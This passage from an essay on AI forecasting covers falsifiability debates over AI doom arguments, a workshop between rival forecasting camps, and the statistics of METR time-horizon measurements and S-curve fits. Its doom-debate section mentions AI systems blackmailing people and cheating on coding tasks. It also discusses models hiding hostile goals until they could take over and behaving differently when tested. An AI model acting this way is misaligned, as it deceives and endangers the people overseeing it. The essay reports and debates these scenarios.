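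Both slogans are easy to defend against contrary evidence. If capability keeps rising, a believer in S-curves can say that the old curve did flatten and that reasoning models started a new one. A believer in breakthroughs can wait for an ordinary improvement and call it a breakthrough. People use the slogans on opposite sides of the argument, but a series of S-curves, each started by a breakthrough, would fit both. The two sides actually disagree about how long the flat stretches last, and neither slogan includes a number for that.

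### The charge against arguments for AI doom

A prominent recent charge of unfalsifiability concerns what very capable AI would do to people, rather than how soon it will arrive. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals alien to ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they mention that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

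Their essay combines several of the four complaints. They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems, because the evidence would then come too late. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then rescuing the theory by maintaining that it had been compatible with such models all along.

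Finally, Barnett and colleagues object to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's goals because developers train AI systems to sound friendly. They reply that one could be just as suspicious of a co-worker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

Some of the essay's other arguments fit poorly with its charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours look human, so they support the opposite conclusion. They add that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. If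 they are right, the theory has testable consequences and the evidence counts against it. That could not be true of an unfalsifiable theory, so their best complaint is about the attempts to rescue the theory from contrary evidence.

*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response with comments signed S.K., disputes that the absence of plots by AI models is evidence against the theory. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive independently or take over, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, the absence of plots is about equally likely whether or not the theory is true (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and it barely counts against the theory. But this argument also supports much of the complaint about timing, since the clearest test would come only once AI systems were powerful enough to take over.

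Defenders can also reply that a theory can be tested only against its rivals. If Yudkowsky and a sceptic both expect AI to become more capable and stay mostly obedient for several years, evidence from those years will not favour either view, and the sceptic's theory is just as untested. Lakatos likewise counted a prediction as novel only if rival theories did not make it. People who warned of dangerous AI decades ago made a risky prediction, since others thought powerful AI was impossible or centuries away. AI's progress favours their view over that one, but not over the view that AI would be both powerful and safe.

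This is a good reply to the claim that the doom argument is uniquely untestable, but it doesn't justify high confidence. If no observation so far could have lowered someone's confidence in a theory, none could have raised it either. Anyone who is 95% sure must then have reached that figure through argument alone.

An argument can give some reason to believe a forecast even before there are examples. Under a repost of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one commenter wrote that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviours only in very capable systems, and that asking for examples now misses the point. But such an argument depends on its premises, and researchers can test some of those early, such as whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

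A claim can be true even when it is hard to check. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implies that the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year. Astronomers did not measure this shift until 1838, because it was too small for their earlier instruments. *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect?* gives an example from the far future, when the galaxies outside our local group will have moved away. Astronomers living then would struggle to test the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, though it would be no less true.

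The philosopher John Norton rejects falsifiability as a standard altogether. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, he argues that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it. Strength of evidence seems a better test of the doom argument too. Barnett and colleagues can still make the serious objection that the book offers very little evidence, without calling the argument unfalsifiable.

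Two people in the comments under the repost tried to settle part of the dispute with a bet. One expected that by around 2035 AI would have brought either extinction or limitless abundance, and that money would be useless in both cases. Winnings from an ordinary bet would therefore be worthless to that person, so the other, a sceptic, offered to pay $1,000 immediately. If neither outcome had arrived by the end of 2034, the sceptic would get back $2,000, scaled up by the growth of world share prices. They had not finalised the terms when the exchange ended. The bet is a good way to test how fast AI will progress, but it could not test the doom argument, because the payments would be the same under extinction and abundance.

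### The search for a near-term disagreement

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes a more organised attempt to find a test. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both writing teams revised until it represented their views.

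They failed because the two groups expect much the same path until "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both groups think that, before that point, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They disagree about the route to it and the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think their argument about real-world feedback applies to strong AGI too, so they don't expect anyone to be able to build it solely in a laboratory.

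The groups shared these predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI could beat the best human experts on every capability test cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently, a prediction that AI's mathematical results in 2026 have put under strain.
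- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

They also agreed on a number of policies.

The groups agree partly because of how the predictions are worded. The first two are about what could happen, so no outcome would contradict them. The groups also agreed that partial automation would speed up research, "but not dramatically so". METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but nobody had specified whether a doubling counts as dramatic.

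Looking only for strongly held disagreements also misses differences of degree. Both groups thought strong AGI before 2029 was unlikely, but the *AI 2027* group said they agreed "only barely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side gives it a 35% chance and the other 2%. If strong AGI does not arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 65 to 98, so the odds that the first side is right rather than the second fall by about a third. If it does arrive, those odds rise more than seventeenfold. A disagreement of this size is testable even though both sides say "probably not", and a dozen smaller ones could together provide a good test.

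The forecasts behind *AI 2027* had also moved later. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the joint statement later that year, these had become 2030, 2035 and 2033. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their model, which are good reasons to revise a forecast. But if the dates kept moving back by more than a year every year, nobody could ever check them.

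Both views have consequences that people could observe, so neither is empty. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. *AI 2027* would be hard to defend if AI fully automated research and progress barely sped up. The two groups planned to keep working together on measurements that could distinguish between their forecasts earlier. The feedback loop is a natural thing to measure, because companies could track how much research output rises with each improvement in their agents long before full automation.

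### What vagueness costs

A vague forecast is hard to prove wrong because it fits many outcomes, but it cannot give a high probability to every one of them. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, so a forecaster whose account fits ten such outcomes cannot have given each a 90% chance.

Suppose two forecasters predict when growth in AI capability will first fall to half its present rate. The ten possible answers are each year from 2027 to 2035 and "later or never". The first forecaster says only that growth will slow at some point and gives each answer 10%. The second names 2029, giving it 55% and the other nine answers 5% each. An observer initially finds the two equally credible.

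| What happens | Vague forecaster's probability | Specific forecaster's probability | Likelihood ratio for the specific forecaster | Observer's confidence in the specific forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halves in 2029 | 10% | 55% | 5.5 | Rises from 50% to 85% |
| Any one of the other nine | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | Falls from 50% to 33% |

If growth halves in 2029, both forecasters may feel vindicated, since both expected a slowdown. But the result would raise the odds favoring the specific forecaster over the vague one 5.5-fold. Two such successes in a row would raise them about 30-fold.

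Naming a year makes sense only for a forecaster who knows something about the question. Over many questions like this one, the specific forecaster scores better than the vague one if the named answer is right more than about 29% of the time. A forecaster who can't beat that rate does better by putting 10% on each answer. The vague forecaster goes wrong by claiming afterwards to have predicted 2029.

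Popper preferred more informative theories and accepted that they are less probable. "Growth will halve in 2029" can never be more probable than "growth will halve at some point", because the first implies the second. That preference suits scientists, who want theories they can test severely. But the energy official, who has to act on what is likely, should value a specific forecast because it is quicker to check, without thinking it more likely to be true.

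### Turning a story into a dated claim

"AI progress will level off" can become something that two people with opposite views could settle. The probabilities below are again invented.

1. Choose one quantity and a public source for it. Here it could be the best score of any publicly available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which cannot settle an argument about progress inside laboratories.

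2. Replace the adjectives with numbers and add a date. For example: "In 2027 and 2028, the best public score will rise by less than half as many points a year as it did in 2025 and 2026."

3. Ask what each story implies. Someone who believes in a plateau beginning soon might give this claim 80%, and someone who expects steady continuation might give it 10%. If the two numbers are close together, the claim will not separate the stories, and it is better to look for a step in the mechanism on which they differ.

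4. Work out in advance what each result would do. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance of a plateau and 80% of continuation. If the claim comes true, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the plateau rises to 67%. If it fails, the ratio is 20 to 90 and the plateau falls to about 5%. Anyone who would refuse to move that far should change the probabilities in step 3 now.

5. Write down the side assumptions and what happens if they break. Epoch might revise its index, in which case both periods should use the revised scores. If it stops publishing the index, a named person decides whether another measure is close enough or the claim is void.

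6. Keep the original wording. A forecaster who wants to explain away a failure can do so by adding a new claim with its own date, and the failed one stays on the record.

7. Check the date against the decision. A result at the end of 2028 would come too late for a loan guarantee in early 2027, though it could still affect later spending on the power station. For the guarantee itself, the official needs a claim that resolves sooner, such as whether data-centre companies will have signed binding contracts for half of the station's output by the end of February 2027.

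## Why past performance data cannot tell the stories apart

The energy official can't wait for most dated claims to resolve, and may turn to existing data instead. METR's record of time horizons covers models released since 2019, and each story implies a different shape for how it continues. A plateau means an S-curve, steady continuation means an exponential, and acceleration means something steeper. But these curves are nearly identical until shortly before they visibly diverge, and the measurements are too rough to show the small differences between them. Fitting curves helps even less with the decline story, because a funding collapse or a ban could interrupt a trend that had shown no sign of slowing.

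### How long an S-curve looks like an exponential

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is capability at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where y is half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E = L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Writing the logistic curve in terms of E gives y = E / (1 + E/L), and rearranging that gives:

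(E − y) / E = y / L

The left side is how far capability is below the exponential, as a fraction of the exponential. The right side is capability as a fraction of its ceiling. So when capability is at 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

The bend then arrives quickly. The ratio of capability gained to capability still to come, y / (L − y), doubles at a constant pace along the whole curve. It is 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1 to 1 at 50%, so it has to grow ninefold, which takes 3.17 doublings. If capability starts out doubling every four months, going from 10% to 50% takes about 13 months. The table follows such a curve through its last few doublings.

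| Stretch of the curve | Time taken | Shortfall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 6% of the ceiling | 4.2 months | 6% |
| 6% to 12.5% | 4.4 months | 12.5% |
| 12.5% to 25% | 4.9 months | 25% |
| 25% to 50% | 6.3 months | 50% |
| 50% to 100% | Never finishes | Approaches 100% |

For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months). The first three rows of the table fall inside that interval. The estimate is also an average over about three years, and a single doubling is much harder to time.

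Individual measurements are even less precise. METR reports that its estimate of a single model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is as large as the whole shortfall at the inflection point. Because the models are tested on mostly the same tasks, they share some of this error, so the trend is more reliable than any single point. But forecasters don't know the original growth rate exactly, and a slightly slower exponential can fit much of the bend. An exponential that doubles every five and a half months matches the curve in the table at 10% and 50% of the ceiling, and differs from it by at most about 12% in between.

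### What happens when people fit the curve anyway

Software will fit an S-curve to almost any rising series and produce a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why that ceiling is usually worth little. They write growth as the product of an engine and a brake:

growth in y = k × y × H(y)

The factor H slows growth as y approaches the ceiling L. It is close to 1 when y is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling, and for the logistic curve it equals 1 − y/L. Early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate k and almost none about H, because H has barely changed. Late in the process, the data determine the ceiling but no longer the initial growth rate.

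Growth need not slow gradually, as it does in the logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth is purely exponential until the quantity being measured reaches half its ceiling. In that case, someone with unlimited, perfectly accurate measurements of time horizons up to five hours could not tell a ceiling of ten hours from a ceiling of a thousand. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will get a ceiling, but only because the formula assumes one.

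*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits to simulated data, from work with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling stays below 20%, with 90% confidence. Time horizon estimates are far less accurate than that, and nobody can know whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

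The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. After fitting S-curves for 22 years, Modis warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs set the ceiling as early and as low as the procedure allows. Modis compensates by running several fits with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later.

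Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a simulated epidemic. Each time they refitted the curve, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, until the real inflection point arrived. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth starts to slow early.

Their real examples are oil and COVID-19. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production has continued to rise. The method does often work for a single region. A paper from July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

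Outside knowledge can make a fit more reliable by limiting how high the curve can go. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and a market has a limited number of customers. Modis recommends S-curves for a well-defined "species" that multiplies within a fixed niche, and thinks they describe the Soviet Union better than the United States, which immigration kept changing. AI is a poor candidate for such a fit because developers have changed the systems a great deal since 2019, above all by training them to reason, and nobody has an independent estimate of how high capability can go.

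### Accelerating curves are no easier to identify

Acceleration is also hard to distinguish from steady growth in early data. In the OECD's acceleration scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, the time horizon would grow about 10-fold in 21 months, compared with 8-fold under steady doubling, a gap well within METR's uncertainty. After five years, it would have grown about 360,000-fold under the OECD's rule and about 380-fold under steady doubling.

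Longer records don't remove the ambiguity. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of progress in storing, sending and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a simple exponential for all six because doubling times had shrunk, but they could not establish which accelerating curve was right. They tried two exponentials joined at a break, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The three curves stayed close together over the past data and then diverged widely. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

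The record for AI is much shorter, and people have already read it in different ways. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March of that year much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described the series as two exponentials, with the faster one starting in 2024. That may be a better description, but as Nagy and colleagues point out, a forecaster who allows one break in a trend cannot tell from the curve alone whether there will be another.

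### The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's data to argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was just as plausible. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried an S-curve, with data that ended earlier, and had reported an inflection point far in the future.

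The logistic curve seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, so its typical miss was about 5 minutes rather than 18.

That result depends on measuring errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true time horizon for two models, whose horizons are 4 minutes and 2 hours. The errors are 4 minutes and 120 minutes, and after squaring, the second counts 900 times as much as the first. A curve that fits the few strongest models well will therefore score best, almost regardless of how well it fits the others. If errors are measured in logarithms instead, being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model, and a curve has to fit the whole record from 2019 to score well.

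METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the minutes, so comparing the fits in minutes favours the logistic curve. That curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it. Logarithms seem the better choice here, because the dispute is about whether the growth rate has changed, and a constant growth rate is a straight line in logarithms.

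Ge and colleagues do not give a number for their ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original set of tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released that July, had a time horizon of 109 minutes. A logistic curve that passed between them at its inflection point in early June would have a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

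Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that. It was not among the 15 models, but in December 2025 METR had estimated it at 289 minutes on the same tasks, with a wide interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR then moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimates for three mid-2025 models by 18% to 55%. The equivalent ceiling on the new tasks would be about four to five and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the lower end of its interval was 8.5 hours. The simple S-curve had failed within three months of publication.

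**Multiplying S-curves.** Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which this failure does not refute. It calculates capability by multiplying two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The reasoning curve applies only to models trained to reason. The fit put the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

They supported it with a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so each technology's S-curve adds to the total growth rate until it levels off. With three technologies, capability might first grow about 20-fold per unit of time, then 7-fold once one has levelled off, then 2.7-fold once two have, and then hardly at all. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

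The theorem shows how capability, modelled as a product of several S-curves, can grow for a long time and then stop when the curves flatten together. However, the growth rate of such a product can only fall, whereas AI time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because it adds reasoning partway through, but other technologies could arrive later too. Ge and colleagues accept this, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

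In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian analysed a series of METR's measurements that ends in May. Their elaborate model and METR's exponential model give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, so the series cannot be used to distinguish them. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against a plateau in the middle of 2026, but it uses a different measure and covers one company.

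Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and did not claim to know that a plateau was coming. Their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they achieved it, even though their ceiling was wrong. METR says it does not fit logistic curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data lead to wildly different ceilings. Both points are correct, but if the data cannot locate a ceiling, they cannot rule out a nearby one. A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling would also show no visible slowdown.

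### Other early calls of a levelling-off

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists premature predictions that a trend would slow or level off. It puts the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first, which is a little harsh given their modest aim. The second example is solar power. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The third is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline slowing while the actual rates kept falling as fast as before. The decline may finally have ended in South Korea, but it has continued in Colombia and Chile.

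These forecasters were right that the trend had to end at some point, but they wrongly expected it to end around the time they were writing. A fitted S-curve also tends to place the end near the time of the forecast. Someone who predicts every year that a trend is about to bend will eventually be right, but only after being wrong many times.

The list shows that such errors happen, but not how often, because the author chose the cases because they had gone wrong. The same post describes a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody was willing to pay for anything faster. A forecaster who had predicted that plateau would not appear on a list of mistakes. For trends that nobody understands, the post uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long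 again as it already has.

### How METR turns test results into hours

So far the time horizons themselves have served as the data, but each one is an estimate from a statistical model. METR runs an AI system several times on each task and fits this formula to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human expert, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h if β is small. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

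The human times are rough too. METR usually averages several experts' successful attempts, and it relies on an estimate when it has no usable attempts. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Fitting a single formula to tasks of all lengths can lower a model's estimated time horizon when its results improve. In a March 2026 review of its own statistics, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if the model had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the few failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the original estimate.

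Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might take off another 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this. A few weeks earlier, METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

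Most of these changes lower the latest estimates and barely change older ones, so they would make recent growth look slower. They are still small compared with the rise since 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes. The record therefore shows that capability on these tasks has grown enormously, but it is much less useful for judging whether growth sped up or slowed down in the last six months, which is what the stories disagree about.

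### How new tasks changed the trend

Even the growth rate depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its test, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then remeasured 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

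METR gives the doubling times below, and the yearly growth follows from them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, old tasks | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The top row hardly changes because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models instead of running them on the new tasks. In the other rows, growth depends heavily on the choice of tasks and even more on the starting year. Growth is faster for later starting years on both sets of tasks, which is some evidence of a real speed-up.

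METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set an improvement that is worth the change in the trend. The new doubling times lie within the old intervals, but METR notes that this is less reassuring than it sounds because the two sets share most of their tasks.

### The last model the test could measure

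METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the larger set, version 1.1, nearly saturated too, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of it. The May estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the estimate for the strongest model depended on very few tasks.

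An interval that wide is compatible with very different trends. Eleven weeks earlier, METR had added Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 12 hours. If the best time horizon had then stopped growing, it would still have been 12 hours in May. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would have reached about 16 hours, and at the 89-day rate, about 22. All three figures lie inside the interval. The measurement ruled out a ceiling of four hours, but it could not show whether progress had stopped in February.

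### What an extra hour means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They then fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes a person.

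The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour was not much harder for AI systems than one that takes a few minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

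This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than a standard version of METR's method did, on all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

The reanalysis suggests that some of the rapid growth around 2023 and 2024 required little improvement in ability, because the longer tasks models began to complete were hardly any harder. Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into hours, the result matched METR's published chart almost exactly. METR's figures may therefore measure models' ability better than they measure the length of the tasks models can complete.

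They also found that repeated attempts contain less information than their number suggests. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been about 60%. Running the same model on the same task again adds little information, so better estimates require more tasks.

All of this concerns software and similar work. In other fields, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. METR found only a weak relationship between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of office work. A chart of time horizons for such work could rise or flatten for reasons that have little to do with AI ability.

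### How a test can create a false plateau or a false acceleration

Suppose that AI ability rises by the same amount every six months, and that the best model passes half of a fixed set of tasks. With a standard logistic scoring curve, the next four pass rates might be 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3 because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the chart looks like an S-curve approaching its ceiling even though ability is still rising at the same rate.

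METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid a ceiling on scores, since a length of time has no maximum, but the tasks it uses only go up to a certain length. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures, and METR can only report a minimum. Three successive models plotted at "at least 16 hours" would form a flat line, even if each could do tasks twice as long as the last. A gap in the record can mislead in the same way. In mid-2026, METR's page listed no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR says it has limited capacity and sometimes skips releases.

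The axis of a chart can make steady progress look like acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every four months might rise from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8. Plotted in hours, the curve gets steeper and steeper, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Steady continuation means a constant growth rate, so only a curve that bends upwards on the logarithmic scale is evidence for acceleration.

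Even that bend can come from the tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by one step every four months, and that each doubling of task length up to 16 hours requires one more step. The time horizon then doubles every four months. If tasks longer than 16 hours are mostly repetitions of shorter ones, each further doubling might require only half a step, and the time horizon would start doubling every two months though ability was rising no faster. If longer tasks instead required new skills and each doubling took two steps, the doubling time would stretch to eight months, which would look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may well rise unusually slowly or steeply with task length beyond the lengths that METR has tested.

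Settling the matter would require longer tasks. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian were still working with the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They put the limit of the available tasks at about 30 hours and thought it would be difficult to go further. Timing several experts on a month-long task would mean paying for months of work, so a longer test would probably rely even more on estimated human times. It could also shift the trend again, as version 1.1 did, and any jump in the chart could come from the new tasks or from new models. METR could separate the two effects by also running older models on the new tasks, if their developers have not withdrawn them. It was unable to do this for some of the oldest models in version 1.1.

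## Setting a prior from almost no information

When several explanations fit the same data, a forecaster's conclusion depends mostly on their prior. People sometimes try to avoid arguing about priors by claiming to know nothing about the causes and using a general rule to set the prior. But all such rules require at least one choice that someone who knew nothing about the causes would have no basis for making.

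### Equal weights

The simplest rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to think one more likely than another. This works well for a die, because its six faces are physically alike. The rule gives acceleration, steady continuation, plateau and decline 25% each.

But the future doesn't have to be divided into those four possibilities. Suppose the energy official lists a plateau near today's level separately from a plateau after five more years of rapid gains, because the two would require very different power stations. Each of the five possibilities now gets 20%, so the chance of a plateau has risen from 25% to 40% without any new information about AI. A colleague who instead splits acceleration in two gets 40% for acceleration and 20% for a plateau.

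A comment on Astral Codex Ten applies the rule by giving equal chances to AI progress that is slower than the trend, on the trend or faster, which the commenter admits is naive. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 66% chance of arriving in the next five to ten years. Splitting "slower" into slow growth, a standstill and a decline, and giving all five outcomes equal chances, would cut that figure to 40%.

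The problem also affects quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose the official knows only that the time horizon's doubling time will be between four and twelve months. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, there is a 25% chance that it is under six months. The same range is equivalent to one to three doublings a year, and if every rate is equally likely, the chance rises to 50%, even though both assumptions are meant to express complete ignorance about the same thing.

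### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. How likely is it to fail to rise tomorrow? Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of failure, and took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start. After n days without a failure, the chance of one on the next day is:

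1/(n + 2)

The result is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one on which the sun rose and one on which it didn't.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

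Davidson did not accept that figure. By the same rule, the people at the Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the trial length. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI within ten years is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how a period is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%, while one who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit.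 If something has not happened in T years, the chance that it won't happen in the next t years is then T/(T + t).

This makes the length of a trial irrelevant, but Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is still a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's solution was to add a little information. The formula is:

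chance of success on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v)

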